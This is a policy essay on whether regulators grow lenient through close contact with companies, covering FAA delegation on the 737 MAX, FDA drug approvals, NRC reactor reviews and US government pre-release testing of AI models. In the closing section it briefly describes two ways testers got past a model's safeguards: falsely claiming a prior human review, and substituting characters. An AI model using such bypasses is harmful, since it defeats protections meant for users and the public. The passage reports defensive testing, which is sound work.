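The FAA delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing. After two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators obtained internal emails and interviewed staff at Boeing and the FAA. They found that Boeing had withheld important information about the aircraft, and that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions. Little in either finding suggests that FAA engineers had grown attached to a design they helped to shape.

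### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

Boeing's delegated unit, which operates under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), had about 1,500 members, then called authorised representatives. Boeing selected, paid and supervised them.

To get new flight-control software approved, for example, Boeing first sends the FAA a certification plan. The plan lists the documents that will show the software meets the rules and proposes which of them Boeing's own unit should approve. The FAA decides which approvals to delegate. Boeing's engineers then run the tests and write the analyses. For a delegated item, an authorised representative checks the work and finds that it complies. The FAA reviews a selection of these findings, concentrating on the riskier ones, and issues the certificate for the whole design.

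The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep those that are new or critical to safety. It can take back an item it has delegated, but with the MAX it mostly delegated more. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

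Before the ODA system began in 2005, the FAA appointed designated engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, communication between the representatives and the FAA's engineers went through Boeing's managers and advisers. This spared the FAA many routine questions, but an international review that the agency commissioned after the crashes found that it prevented representatives from raising concerns freely.

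The system also gives established companies an advantage over newcomers, because companies with long experience of delegation can appoint unit members with little FAA involvement.

### The flight-control software on the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights that crashed, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover.

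Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, a group of its employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. An authorised representative agreed with this approach.

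According to the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2020), Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not examine it in detail, although the agency at first kept the right to approve the main safety analyses that covered it.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS that allowed it to activate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

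Boeing did not update the affected certification plans or notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they didn't tell the agency's other offices. In December 2016 the FAA accepted Boeing's safety analysis of the stabiliser and delegated final approval of the analysis to Boeing. The next month it rejected another analysis that covered MCAS, because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

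The international review concluded that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special paper on MCAS if they had fully understood the system. Writing that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA's files contained 88 such papers on the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS.

Keeping the final approvals inside the FAA might not have been enough. In a draft review after the first crash, the agency judged that an independent reviewer could not have assessed Boeing's safety analysis effectively from the document alone. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published by the DOT Office of Inspector General in February 2021, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's assessments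 of MCAS until after the first crash.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The most serious omission concerned a simulator test in November 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result repeatedly in internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Four authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule specifically required them to do so.

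Some representatives raised concerns inside Boeing. In December 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016 another asked what would happen if the software activated repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble with this in flight. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Neither concern reached the FAA. Working for Boeing had not stopped these employees from spotting the weaknesses that later contributed to both crashes, but the system gave them little reason or opportunity to take their doubts to the regulator.

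In another case a rule did apply, because the approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In 2017 Boeing learned that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it kept delivering them without telling its customers or the FAA. An authorised representative knew about the fault and did not report it.

Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, the company's lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly described the software to the FAA by name and as a "new" system. The committee accepted that Boeing had provided such information and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. The committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing's handling of the manuals and the test result was deliberate deception or poor judgement.

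Whatever the motive for these omissions, they are not evidence that the FAA was lenient. An engineer who never saw the ten-second result could not have excused it. The official who agreed to change the manual also lacked the relevant information, although a more sceptical official might have asked whether the design had changed.

### Where FAA managers overruled their engineers

Better evidence of leniency comes from disputes in which the FAA knew the facts. One dispute concerned the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. Fragments from a broken engine can cut through an aircraft's controls, so the rules require designers to minimise the danger. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse a paper that would let Boeing show compliance without changing the design. An internal review board called in a panel of four more FAA engineers and two managers, which concluded in January 2017 that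 the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety.

The board agreed with the panel, but the part of the FAA responsible replied that the agency had followed all its rules and procedures, and closed the matter in Boeing's favour. The House committee counted at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, who had recommended otherwise. The committee accepted that managers may overrule their staff, but objected that these managers had done so without substantively answering the engineers' concerns.

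The other dispute was over the 787, which has wings made largely of carbon fibre. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a lightning strike and keep it from igniting the fuel. In late 2018 Boeing stopped using the foil, and it made about 40 sets of wings this way before asking for approval. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision.

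One FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing was gaming the system, because it could now argue that refusing approval would disrupt deliveries and waste millions of dollars. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's safety chief, replied that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval.

Neither feature caused the MAX crashes, and the managers may have been right about the engineering. But the engineers who knew the designs best objected and their superiors gave way to Boeing, which does not fit the idea that reviewers become attached to their earlier advice. If the managers were too lenient, pressure from an important company is a more likely explanation, and replacing the engineers would not have helped.

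The FAA was also slow to punish violations. By September 2020 it had not penalized Boeing over the sensor alert, more than a year after the agency's acting head confirmed that Boeing had been required to deliver aircraft with the alert working. Enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification staff fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019, according to congressional auditors quoted by the committee. This followed a 2015 policy of using training and counseling to correct many violations. The fall could reflect better cooperation or weaker discipline, and the auditors found that the FAA had not evaluated which.

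The committee's Democratic staff concluded that the FAA had suffered regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's strict standard would also require them to show that Boeing's influence moved decisions away from the public interest. The rudder and lightning cases come closest to meeting this standard. The MCAS case is weaker evidence of capture, because missing information and poor communication between FAA offices explain much of what went wrong.

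A separate inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee, begun under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same question Boeing's 2012 test had raised.

### What the staff reported

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee describes the first result in one place as pressure that people had experienced and in another as "potential" pressure. A respondent could perceive potential pressure on a colleague without having faced any personally. The survey came before the crashes, so hindsight about them could not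 have influenced the answers.

The FAA's own survey, which the research organisation MITRE ran from October 2019 to February 2020, went to all 7,147 employees of the agency's aviation safety organisation. Only 1,814 (25%) responded. The results below, for some of the questions, come from the House committee's account of the draft report.

| View | Group | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA does not delegate certification work appropriately | All aviation safety staff | 43% |
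| The same | Aircraft certification staff | 54% |
| External pressure, such as from industry, gets in the way of safety decisions | Aircraft certification staff | 56% |
| Safety lacks enough resources and staff | All aviation safety staff | 52% |
| My front-line manager supports safety | All aviation safety staff | 71% |
| I am comfortable reporting safety concerns | All aviation safety staff | 69% |

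Elsewhere the committee describes the 43% as people who thought the FAA delegated too much. Most of them probably meant that, but some may have thought that the agency delegates the wrong tasks, or delegates to the wrong people.

The low response rate makes the 43% figure very uncertain. It represents about 780 people, or 11% of the workforce. If those who did not respond were half as likely to hold this view, the true figure would be about 27%. The survey also took place after the second crash, amid heavy criticism of the agency, which may have made staff more critical or more willing to speak.

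Most respondents trusted their immediate manager on safety, but MITRE reported that many thought senior leaders were too concerned with industry's business goals. This contrast is harder to explain by general discontent. One employee complained that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". The engineers' objections to the rudder cable and the missing foil failed in the same way.

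### The argument for keeping delegation

In January 2020, a special committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes reached a more favourable verdict, judging the delegation system sound and advising against dismantling it.

Aviation authorities outside the US also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products in more detail than most government employees do. Supporters of delegation can also point to the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year. But many of the aircraft flying in that period were certified before the ODA system existed. The FAA grounded both the 787 and the MAX, which were developed under that system.

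The House committee examined only Boeing's unit, so it could not show that delegation works badly in general. The international review noted that the FAA let Boeing's unit accept some certification plans, which did not appear to be common practice elsewhere. But an engineer at GE Aviation later told Senate investigators that he had to prepare engines for tests that he also conducted for the FAA, so the conflict of interest is not confined to Boeing.

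The practical argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few staff to do the work itself. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 62 authorised representatives. If each representative spent a fifth of their time on FAA work, replacing them would take about 300 full-time engineers, more than twelve times as many as the office had. Taxpayers would have to pay for them unless Congress let the FAA charge for design reviews.

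The shortage is a good reason not to abolish delegation overnight, but it also makes delegation harder to supervise. It can also lead the FAA to delegate work for the wrong reason. The logic of delegation is that an item's risk should decide who reviews it, but in June 2019 an FAA employee objected that managers were handing Boeing a safety assessment for the 787 because the agency could not keep up with the delivery schedule.

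### Changes since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), the law requires the FAA to approve each member of a company's ODA unit and to assign safety advisers who work directly with those members. This restores some of the contact that the ODA system had removed. The law also bars the FAA from delegating findings on safety-critical design features until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. That rule responds to the MCAS failure, in which Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly.

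The law extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and required a yearly survey of the FAA's safety culture. But the FAA missed the September 2021 deadline for a review of its workforce, and its Boeing office still had only 25 engineers and technical project managers for about 1,500 representatives. The DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could effectively identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations.

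The law also set up an expert panel to examine Boeing. Its 24 members interviewed 250 employees, read 4,000 pages of company documents and issued 53 recommendations in February 2024, without dissent. In April 2024, three panel members testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). Javier de Luis, an engineer whose sister died in the second crash, said that employees heard managers say that safety came first but saw production targets take priority. Members of the delegated unit had told the panel the same. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, said that a reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that interference was still occurring.

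In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken this power back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one newly built aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so the change gave Boeing no more power over the design.

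The alternating weeks offer a rare chance to test delegation. If Boeing's employees are more lenient than FAA inspectors, aircraft certified in Boeing's weeks should later show more defects that an inspector could have caught. The comparison would be fair only if Boeing did not save its more doubtful aircraft for its own weeks.

### Early meetings compared with delegation

In some ways, the FAA's engineers had too little contact with Boeing's, although the MAX case is often cited as a warning against closeness between regulators and companies. The FAA's engineers did not see the ten-second result, and the people who worried about the single sensor had no easy way to tell them. Regular technical meetings might have revealed both, if Boeing's employees had been willing to speak openly. In pre-application engagement, the regulator's own staff would also still have made the final finding.

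The case does show that a regulator can keep relying on an early description of a product after the product has changed, which is also a risk with early meetings. Boeing introduced MCAS as a small addition to a familiar system, and the FAA decided how closely to look at it partly on that basis. Three years later Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA did not reconsider its approach. A nuclear or drug reviewer could make the same mistake without any bias. The NRC guards against this by attaching conditions to each topical report it approves, but staff still have to notice when a new design no longer meets them.

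Early advice can also be too weak. In 1997, while reviewing an earlier 737, the FAA told Boeing that new engines would require another look at the protection of the plane's flight controls, and that it favoured more separation and backup near the engines. When the MAX's rudder cable came up for review almost two decades later, FAA engineers objected to the design, but their managers accepted it.

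## Case files: long early contact that ended in approval and in refusal

Four cases from the FDA and the NRC provide mixed evidence on whether staff can still refuse a company after working with it for a long time. The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm looks most like a case of reviewers becoming committed to a product, although the official who led the work was hopeful before it began. With eteplirsen, a muscle-disease drug, the reviewers wanted to refuse approval, but a senior official overruled them. The NRC refused the reactor company Oklo's application after more than three years of early contact. During the NRC's review of NuScale's reactor, an independent committee pressed a safety question when the staff had almost finished.

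### Aduhelm: a year of joint work before the application

In 2015 Biogen started two large trials of aducanumab, later sold as Aduhelm. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. On 21 March 2019 the company stopped both trials because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. That analysis used data only up to December 2018. When later data were added, patients on the high dose in one trial seemed to decline slightly more slowly than those on a placebo, by 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, which had the same design, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on a placebo.

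At a conference in May 2019, a Biogen executive described the findings to Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neurology division. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June. FDA staff proposed there that they and the company analyse the data jointly, and listed five conclusions the work might support, ranging from full approval to a finding that the drug did not work.

*Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a set of documents released by two House committees, includes the minutes of the working group's first session, on 2 July. A leadership team from both sides would meet twice a week and update Dunn and a Biogen vice president weekly. Its first task was to use statistical models to estimate what the trials' results would have been if they had run to the end.

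The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and June 2020. They identified at least 45 working-group meetings with Dunn and the vice president, seven without them, and 66 calls and email exchanges among smaller groups. All of these contacts took place before Biogen completed its application on 7 July 2020.

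The FDA kept no official record of the 66 exchanges apart from the emails that arranged them. Biogen took the minutes of the working meetings and emailed them to the agency, which did not file them consistently. The true number of meetings is unknown. The health department's inspector general later found only 13 with Biogen in the FDA's records, according to *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals* in Becker's Hospital Review.

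The FDA also reached a provisional view on approval during this period. In September 2019 one of its statisticians told colleagues, in a talk the neurology team did not attend, that Biogen lacked substantial evidence that the drug worked. The next month, nine months before the application, the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed towards full approval.

At about the same time, the neurology division stopped inviting the statisticians to the working meetings. The House committees note that this happened after the statisticians had raised concerns. According to the FDA's internal review, one of the released documents, the division told the statisticians it no longer needed them because the work had moved on to how patients' exposure to the drug related to its effects. The statisticians still attended the formal meetings with Biogen and repeated their doubts there.

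### The advisers' rejection and the change of route

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it usually follows but does not have to. The agency and the company normally give the committee separate briefing documents. For Aduhelm they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, all for cancer drugs. FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's section. The statisticians first saw the draft two or three days before their comments were due. Their dissent appeared as an appendix starting on page 246.

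The joint document did not persuade the advisers. When they met on 6 November 2020, none of the 11 recommended approval. In the spring of 2021 an internal council of senior FDA staff also considered full approval, and most members thought the evidence was insufficient. Several recommended another trial.

The FDA then switched its legal route to accelerated approval. This lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, which the company must confirm afterwards. In November, Dunn had told the outside advisers that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way. By 26 April 2021, less than three weeks after the council's last meeting, his office was recommending accelerated approval on the basis of amyloid. The head of the drug centre and other senior officials agreed, while the head of the statistics office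 dissented. The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June without asking the outside advisers about the new route, and three of them resigned.

The FDA had finished its internal review of the affair eight days earlier. The review found "no evidence" that the contacts before the application were "anything but appropriate", given the need for treatments and the unusual data. But the reviewers judged the joint briefing document inappropriate because the agency's own experts disagreed, and they recommended better records. They worked for the drug centre they were judging and interviewed only six officials, so their approval of the early contacts is not strong evidence. Their criticisms are more persuasive because the centre had little to gain from making them.

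After the House report, the FDA said that frequent contact with companies was part of its job and that it had begun making changes, according to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval*. The article also notes that Democrats led both committees. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA "collaborated" with Biogen on Aduhelm approval, says inquiry*, Biogen stood by its conduct and quoted the internal review's favourable finding. That finding covers the contacts before the application but not the joint document.

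### Was it commitment?

Some of this is what we would expect if the reviewers had become committed to the drug. Dunn's office decided in 2019 that the drug probably deserved full approval. When the council rejected that case, the office recommended approval on another ground. People who had not taken part in the work were much harder to convince.

But Dunn was already optimistic in June 2019, before the working group existed, when he thought the better trial might be "a home run", according to the internal review. A year of joint work may have strengthened that opinion, but it cannot have created it. The statisticians also attended the early sessions and stayed sceptical, although they had less contact and had not built the later analyses. Training may explain the split better than contact does, since statisticians are generally wary of analyses that researchers devise after seeing the results.

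New evidence may also explain the change of route. The FDA told the House committees that it had relied partly on trials of two similar drugs, and that some of the data from those trials were not available when the outside advisers met. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that one of these drugs, lecanemab, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. This result supports the FDA's reasoning about amyloid, but it doesn't show that Aduhelm helps patients.

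Haste also played a part. The FDA wanted a decision by December 2020, before its user-fee deadline. Reviewers on both sides of the dispute said that this target would have made it very difficult to postpone the advisers' meeting to settle their disagreement. An agency with less contact with the company but the same timetable might have made the same mistake.

### Eteplirsen: an early opinion at the top

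In the eteplirsen case, the FDA's reviewers also worked closely with the company, Sarepta. They helped it improve its laboratory tests for dystrophin, the muscle protein that boys with the disease lack. Staff from the drug centre watched some of the later tests. The reviewers still concluded unanimously that the FDA should not approve the drug.

Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, disagreed with them. Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, lists 15 briefings on the drug that she attended and calls her direct involvement unprecedented. Eight took place between July 2013 and April 2014, more than a year before Sarepta applied in June 2015, and one was a brainstorming session with the company. Woodcock later told an internal review board that she had leaned towards approval as early as 2014 and had wanted to persuade the reviewers to take a more flexible view. Luciana Borio,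 the FDA's acting chief scientist, reports the board's findings in a memo in the FDA's *Summary Review* (2016).

The outside advisers voted 7–6 against accelerated approval in April 2016. According to Unger, Woodcock made clear on 4 May, before she had seen drafts of the final reviews, that she intended to approve the drug. In June she wrote to Sarepta that if new muscle samples showed a "meaningful" increase in dystrophin, the FDA expected to approve the drug within four business days. The average increase was about 0.3% of the normal level. Woodcock admitted that this was disappointing, and the four days passed without an approval, but in July she decided in the drug's favour.

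Unger appealed. Borio's board found that he had been given enough opportunity to argue his case, and it advised against sending the matter back to Woodcock. Because the board's job was to check the procedure, it urged FDA commissioner Robert Califf to examine the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do so. Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgment in September, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Eteplirsen was still on sale in January 2025, more than eight years after its approval, though its confirmatory trial had not yet shown that it worked, according to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*.

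The reviewers' refusal does not fit a simple theory of commitment, though Woodcock's behaviour comes closer. She formed an opinion early, told others about it and kept it when the new results disappointed her. Her letter to Sarepta would also have made a refusal more awkward.

She gave other reasons, though. She had long believed that the centre's reviewers were too cautious about accelerated approval. At the advisers' meeting she argued that refusing a drug that works is also a serious mistake, and that patients suffer most of the harm. She would probably have taken the same view of a similar drug from a company she had never met.

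Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. This argument is harder to defend, since a company's finances are not part of the legal test for approval. Sarepta also had unusually direct access to her. In emails released later, its officials complained to her about the reviewers' requests, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Complained To Woodcock About Exondys 51 Review Early And Often*.

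Early involvement by a senior official can also silence subordinates. A member of the review team told the board that Woodcock's draft decision contained new arguments about scientific literature the reviewer knew well. The reviewer made no comments because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind.

### Oklo: refusal after years of meetings

Oklo, a California start-up, began talking to the NRC in 2016 about Aurora, a very small reactor it wanted to build in Idaho. It applied in March 2020 for a licence to build and operate the reactor, and the NRC accepted the application for review that June. The agency refused the application on 6 January 2022. Its staff said Oklo's information about possible accidents and about which equipment mattered for safety had significant gaps. Oklo was free to apply again.

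The Oklo case shows that more than three years of early contact do not make refusal impossible. But it is a fairly easy test, because the staff found only that Oklo had not supplied enough information. That is less awkward than declaring a design unsafe after years of discussing it, and it does not require reviewers to disown their advice. A harder test would be a company that had won approval for several topical reports and then submitted a complete application with a serious flaw in a part the staff had already endorsed.

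Early engagement also failed in its main purpose here, because basic questions about accidents were still open 19 months into the formal review. The staff may have been too vague in the early meetings, perhaps because the NRC avoids acting as a consultant. Oklo may instead have understood the advice and disagreed with it, since it was arguing that so small a reactor needed a much simpler safety analysis. If so, more meetings would not have helped.

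### NuScale: a late question from a second body

Congress created the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, in 1957 to advise on reactor safety. The committee reviews the NRC staff's work on new designs and reports to the agency's commissioners. When the committee was finishing its review of NuScale's small reactor in 2020, NuScale had been in contact with the staff for about 12 years, including the formal review.

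The committee was concerned about boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and hold back the chain reaction. In some accidents, water in NuScale's reactor would boil and condense, leaving most of its boron behind. This diluted water could collect in the space around the core. If enough of it flowed into the core at once, the chain reaction could restart and might damage the fuel.

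NuScale changed the design to make the water mix better, partly by adding holes to the structure that channels water above the core. In July 2020 the committee supported approval but warned that operators trying to recover from an accident might still push diluted water into the core. The staff completed their safety evaluation the following month.

A new group of experts had therefore forced attention to a serious problem after the company and the staff had been in contact for more than a decade. The staff may have grown attached to the design or stopped looking at parts they thought they understood. But any second team of specialists will find some things the first missed, even if the first was unbiased. The behaviour of water and boron in an accident is also hard to predict, and late changes to a design can create new problems. To blame the staff's commitment to the design, an investigator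 would need to show that they had seen the danger earlier and played it down.

NuScale had to alter its design near the end of a 42-month review, when changes are expensive. The committee might have raised the problem sooner if it had studied the reactor in detail during the early years, but that long involvement with the design could have made its members less independent.

### The four cases compared

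| Case | Early contact before the application | Records | Who decided | Second body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aduhelm | About a year of joint analysis after the trials stopped | Incomplete; 66 exchanges not officially recorded | Senior FDA officials | Outside advisers opposed full approval; nobody asked them about accelerated approval | Approved 2021; Biogen withdrew it in 2024 |
| Eteplirsen | Eight briefings for the centre's head, July 2013 to April 2014 | Dated list of briefings; written dissent | Head of the drug centre; commissioner deferred | Advisers voted 7–6 against; review board checked procedure | Approved 2016; benefit unconfirmed by January 2025 |
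| Oklo | More than three years | Much correspondence public, except proprietary details | NRC staff | Refusal came before a full committee review | Refused 2022; free to reapply |
| NuScale | More than eight years | Much correspondence public, except proprietary details | NRC staff, then commissioners | Safeguards committee pressed the boron question | Design changed; staff approval 2020, certified 2023 |

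The two companies with the longest early contact got a refusal and a demand for changes, while the two drugs with shorter contact won approval against expert advice. These cases don't establish that longer contact makes regulators stricter, because the reactor cases come from a different agency under different laws, and the drugs, unlike the reactors, had many dying patients asking for them.

These cases also cannot show how often early contact leads to a bad decision, because people wrote about them for being unusual. The inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and found that the FDA took a consistent approach in 21, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). The other three were Aduhelm, eteplirsen and Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. Two approvals picked at random from the 24 would have only about a 1%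 chance of both being among those three.

The figure of three in 24 also doesn't show how often early meetings lead to leniency, because the inspector general was looking for ignored objections, poor records and similar problems, and the sample contained no refusals. An estimate would have to start from all applications, including those that companies abandoned, and compare similar products with more and less early contact. That comparison would require proper records of the FDA's meetings with companies, and the FDA accepted the inspector general's recommendation to keep them.

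### Political pressure on the NRC since 2025

The NRC's newer decisions have become harder to use as evidence about commitment. In May 2025 President Trump accused the agency of excessive caution in Executive Order 14300, which required it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order called for fixed caps on hourly fees to enforce the deadlines, and for a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, with the NRC reviewing only new risks. The following month Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

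The order also told the NRC to cut the safeguards committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus the committee's reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". NuScale's boron problem would probably have qualified, because the design was new. But someone has to notice a problem before the committee can decide to focus on it, and a smaller committee has fewer chances to notice one.

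Supporters of the order can argue that the old NRC refused or discouraged reactors that were safe enough. Suppose that 90 of 100 proposed designs are acceptable. A cautious agency refuses ten of these by mistake, along with eight of the ten bad designs. Under pressure to approve, it refuses only one acceptable design and two bad ones. Nine more acceptable designs go ahead, but the share of approved designs that are bad rises from 2.4% to 8.2%, so approval becomes weaker evidence that a design is safe. The share of refused designs that are bad also rises, from 44% to 67%, which makes refusal stronger evidence of a fault.

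X-energy's permit of November 2026 is hard to interpret because it came after more than eight years of contact with the NRC and almost a year and a half after the order. Good early work might explain the quick approval without any leniency. If the reviewers were more lenient than they would once have been, either attachment to the design or pressure from the White House could be the reason. If the NRC now refused a company with long early contact, that would be better evidence of independence than the Oklo decision was, because the staff would have had to resist both the attachment and the pressure.

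## Government testing of AI models before release: who takes part and on what terms

The US has no licensing law for AI models. Instead, the government tests them before release under voluntary agreements with five developers, and since August 2026 it has had a second voluntary arrangement whose text it keeps secret. Public evidence gives some support to the worry about unequal access. There is almost no public evidence that testers have become lenient, and somewhat more that the government has pressured companies.

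### The CAISI agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration later renamed it. CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

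According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

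CAISI also gives feedback. In one case, it found that people could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human review had already happened or by substituting characters in their text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

NIST's announcement leaves out who pays for the tests, how long they take, how many people carry them out and whether a developer can comment on the results before CAISI reports them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2024 agreements also did not provide for public transparency about testing. Without such records, outsiders cannot compare models by how much early contact their developers had with the government, the way researchers compared the FDA's breakthrough drugs.

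### The June 2026 order and the action against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to AI models. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), says the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified test of its hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

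The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer. According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the department reportedly acted after Amazon gave the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

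On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

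Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, and makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standards, has a say in who gets early access and has shown that it can take a model off the market. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies can hardly treat a government request as optional.

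The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). According to Just Security, a president could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without some basis in statute. But in June the government used its existing powers over exports to much the same effect.

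Conner seems right about the power, although the evidence comes mainly from two episodes in one month. But as a form of licensing, the arrangement lacks the features that make NRC licensing tolerable to applicants, such as published criteria. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Henry and Ottaviani's case for fixing a standard in advance applies here, because a developer who doesn't know the standard cannot tell how much safety work would be enough.

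### The framework that the White House will not publish

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and described it to invited companies three days later. According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. Officials from several offices would share the review. The model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it.

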